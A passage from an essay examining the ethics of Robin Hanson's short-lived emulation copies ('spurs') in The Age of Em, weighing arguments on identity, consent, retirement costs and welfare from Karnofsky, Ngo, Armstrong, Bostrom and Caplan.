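The workday limit keeps spurs at the mild end of this scale, but Hanson expects ems to accept longer losses too. He suggests that depressed or lovesick ems might go back to versions of themselves from before the trouble began, which could erase months of experience. Schwitzgebel imagines a very similar case in which the restored Shriya becomes depressed and ends her life so that an earlier version can try again, and he asks whether that is suicide. The comparison with the party fits these cases poorly, because the em also loses everything else it did in those months.

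### Who wakes up

The main objection to Hanson is that the party-goer will wake up and have another day, even without remembering this one, while a spur in its last minute has nothing to look forward to. Making spurs shorter reduces how much experience is lost, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a one-hour spur has no next morning either.

The Hacker News commenter AgentME uses a thought experiment about merging to question whether ending a spur harms it. If a copy merged with its original after the task and both sets of memories survived, the copy would have nothing to fear. Now suppose that just before the merger, the copy's memory reverts to its state at the scan, much as if it had blacked out from drinking. The original already has those memories, so the merger adds nothing. It is then hard to see what a spur loses by ending without the merger.

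This is a good argument against anyone who thinks survival consists of memories and character. It is less effective against someone who thinks a particular stream of experience has to continue, because they can say this is why the merger mattered. AgentME asks readers to picture the merged body as made from half of each body's material, and without the merger no part of the copy carries on.

Holden Karnofsky's *What counts as death?*, which draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, gives a more radical reply. Karnofsky thinks that he stops existing at every moment and that a new person replaces him. He cares about his future selves the way he cares about friends, largely because they will continue his projects and relationships. On this account, the party-goer doesn't wake up either, and the person who does is someone else who has a great deal in common with the person who drank.

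Karnofsky would be happy for someone to vaporise him and create a copy elsewhere. A spur's situation is slightly worse. Karnofsky's copy would start from his last moment, whereas the original split off from the spur at the start of the task, so after an hour's work each has had an hour of experience that the other lacks. That is still a very small difference, and the original can carry on nearly everything the spur cares about. It can't carry on a friendship the spur has just made, so on this view too a year apart would be much worse than an hour.

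But someone can accept Karnofsky's account and still reject Hanson's conclusion. In a footnote, Karnofsky says he cares more about his projects and relationships than about whether his future selves get to exist, and that others could accept his view and feel differently. Someone who cared more about their future selves would regret the moments the spur never had, even if nobody persists from one moment to the next.

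In *My attitude towards death*, AI researcher Richard Ngo disputes the objection's premise. He argues that duplicates are strong evidence against the popular idea of a single thread of experience that either continues or breaks. The original and the spur start with the same mind, so it does seem arbitrary to say that an em's thread leads only to the original. Still, an hour later the spur has had experiences that nobody else has had. A critic can think it bad for that hour-long thread to break without believing that it began before the copying.

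Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. The intuition that forgetting a party is harmless seems to be one of these. A human who forgets a party is always still alive the next day, so nobody has had to work out whether forgetting is harmless in itself or only because the person survives.

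Experience won't settle the matter either. An original can always report that it feels fine, and a spur that has ended can't report anything.

### Why ems might accept it anyway

In his TED talk, Hanson says a short-term copy could think of itself as a new creature with a short life and hate the idea, or as part of a larger creature that won't remember this part. He expects ems to take the second attitude because it helps them get along. That would be a reason to take it even if it were mistaken, so his prediction about how ems will feel doesn't depend on who is right about identity.

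An em that hates the idea of ending won't agree to make spurs, so employers select one that doesn't mind and copy it as often as they like. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander calls the truth of Hanson's view "almost irrelevant", because at least some ems will hold it, and those ems will be the ones who volunteer. Even if only one person in 1,000 felt this way, a world of eight billion would contain eight million of them, far more than the 1,000 clans that dominate Hanson's scenario.

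An em's calm before the copying isn't very good evidence of how it will feel at the end, though. Hanson's plumber makes a thousand copies a day. After 20 years he remembers about 7,300 working days, and on every one of them he was the copy that carried on. All of today's thousand copies share those memories, but 999 of them will not carry on after today.

A clan could check whether its spurs stay calm by recording their last minutes. With so many spurs ending every day, even rare cases of panic would show up quickly, and a clan whose spurs panicked would probably lose work to clans whose spurs didn't. So competition would favour ems that are still content near the end, whether or not their contentment is justified.

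### Whether the agreement binds the spur

Hanson suggests in The Age of Em that ems are more grateful than humans to exist, and readier to accept their place, because they remember agreeing to it. Unlike a human, who never chose to be born, a spur that complains about its short life can at least remember choosing it.

It isn't clear how much this agreement justifies. If the spur and the original are different people, the original had no authority to agree to end someone else's life. If they are the same person, the spur did agree, but people can usually withdraw their consent to something serious, such as an operation, until it happens. Hanson can answer that the em only agreed to forget an hour, and that holding someone to that is less harsh than holding them to a promise to die. But that answer relies on the argument about the party, so the agreement can't make up for a flaw in that argument.

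Some of the people who agreed most readily to create a spur would have thought least about what happens to it. In *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's discussion of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), one participant predicts that some people would consent to being copied with few or no assurances about the copy's fate. The participant's example is egoists who don't identify with their copies. Their consent is worth very little, because they are consenting on behalf of someone they regard as a stranger.

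Egoists would also make bad spurs. An egoist's copy is an egoist too, and has no reason to spend its only hour working for an original it doesn't care about. Employers would do better with ems that identify with all their copies, so competition might remove the most worthless kind of consent without a ban.

In his chapter summaries, Hanson mentions that ems feel more strongly that they own their existence if they can veto copies, and that ems usually have a right to suicide. A veto helps only before the copying, and a right to suicide helps only an em that wants to end, so neither helps a spur that agreed to end and now wants to go on. Hanson gives no rule for that case in the summaries, and he doesn't specify there whether the spur, the original or the employer would choose between ending and retiring.

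If every spur could choose to retire, it would matter much less whether the earlier agreement was binding. The cost of such a right is easy to estimate, though the figures here are illustrative and not Hanson's. Suppose that the spur retires to milli-em speed, that hardware prices stay level and that someone invests money for its upkeep. If the investment doubles every month, as Hanson expects the em economy to do, the amount needed at the start is

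0.001 × 730 / ln 2 ≈ 1.05 hardware-hours,

because a milli-em uses a thousandth of a hardware-hour per clock hour and a month has about 730 hours. This leaves out the cost of storing the spur's mind.

If lasting ems work 12 hours a day, retiring a one-hour spur at a thousandth of human speed (as a "milli-em") would use up the whole hardware-hour that the spur saves. For a 12-hour spur, it would take about 9 per cent of the saving. Employers could also offer retirement at a millionth of human speed, which would use less than four seconds of hardware time, but the spur would experience only about half a minute per calendar year. If only one spur in 100 changed its mind about ending, milli-em retirement for those spurs would take about 1 per cent of what all the one-hour spurs save, so an employer that ended them anyway could hardly claim that retirement was too expensive.

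### Mass death and lives worth living

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on the risks of AI, objected to Hanson's scenario as a whole in an online discussion with him. He said he would welcome many kinds of change, even a future without mathematicians, men or any copy of himself, if it avoided a Malthusian world, in which the population grows until everyone lives near subsistence. He expected such a world to be full of death, with little individual choice and possibly a lot of pain.

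His complaint about death depends, at least for spurs, on the dispute over identity. His complaint about choice concerns consent, and his complaint about pain concerns welfare. An answer to one complaint needn't answer the others.

Hanson replied that, if people use the word "death" broadly enough, almost any competitive world contains a great deal of it. He added that this hardly means individuals will often feel terror at approaching death, since terror depends far more on framing and psychology. That is a reasonable reply about welfare, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks spurs die, because most people think it is wrong to kill a person painlessly in their sleep, even though the victim is never afraid.

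When another participant pressed him on whether the em world would be good, Hanson said that it would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him. Armstrong cared more about quality, and said he would rather the animals and humans of the past had lived better lives than been more numerous.

When so many lives last only an hour, it may be fairer to count hours than lives. Suppose a lasting em spends 12 hours of its day working, 8 sleeping and 4 at leisure. On the same hardware, spurs could spend all 24 hours working. If sleep has no value in itself and an hour of work has some, the spurs' day is better in total as long as an hour of leisure is worth less than three hours of work. Hanson expects ems to love their jobs, and such ems might well meet that condition, but if the work is miserable, extra spurs make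 things worse.

Bostrom is less sure than Hanson that ems would be happy. According to *Superintelligence 18*, he expects it will often be convenient to copy an emulation and turn the copy off later, and gives other reasons why very short lives might be optimal for some purposes. But he doesn't think it's obvious that emulations would enjoy working all the time. Employers would probably select people who like to work, and emulations would be free of some of today's sources of unhappiness, such as injury. It matters a lot whether happy workers also work harder, because if they don't, competition gives employers little reason to keep them happy.

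The same post quotes a passage in which Hanson compares people who reject the em world to parents thinking of disowning a child. He urges them to look at that world from its residents' point of view first, but if they still want to disown it, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." His advice is sensible for many of the book's stranger details but less useful for judging spurs, because by his own account competition selects the residents partly for not minding the ending of spurs.

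Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson greatly overstates how good em life would be. Hanson argues that ems needn't suffer hunger, pain or sudden death, and that employers today hardly ever use pain to motivate people in advanced jobs. Caplan replies on Econlib that free workers would quit if an employer tried this but slaves can't, and that fear of execution strongly motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson accepts that em slavery is possible but thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from it.

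Threatening to execute a spur wouldn't achieve much if it is about to end anyway and doesn't mind. Pain might work, and so might the promise of a comfortable retirement, but the promise is a strong incentive only for a spur that minds ending. An employer who relied on that promise would need workers who mind ending, an attitude Hanson expects competition to eliminate. Caplan's criticism is also in some tension with his prediction that firms would select ems for docility, since docile workers need fewer threats.

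A week later, again on Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that "an infinite population of ems" wouldn't mitigate it. He had already accused Hanson of quietly assuming that ems are as human as anyone else. Trillions of ems count as a gain for Hanson only if they have experiences. Armstrong needs the same assumption, because a spur has no life to lose if ems feel nothing.
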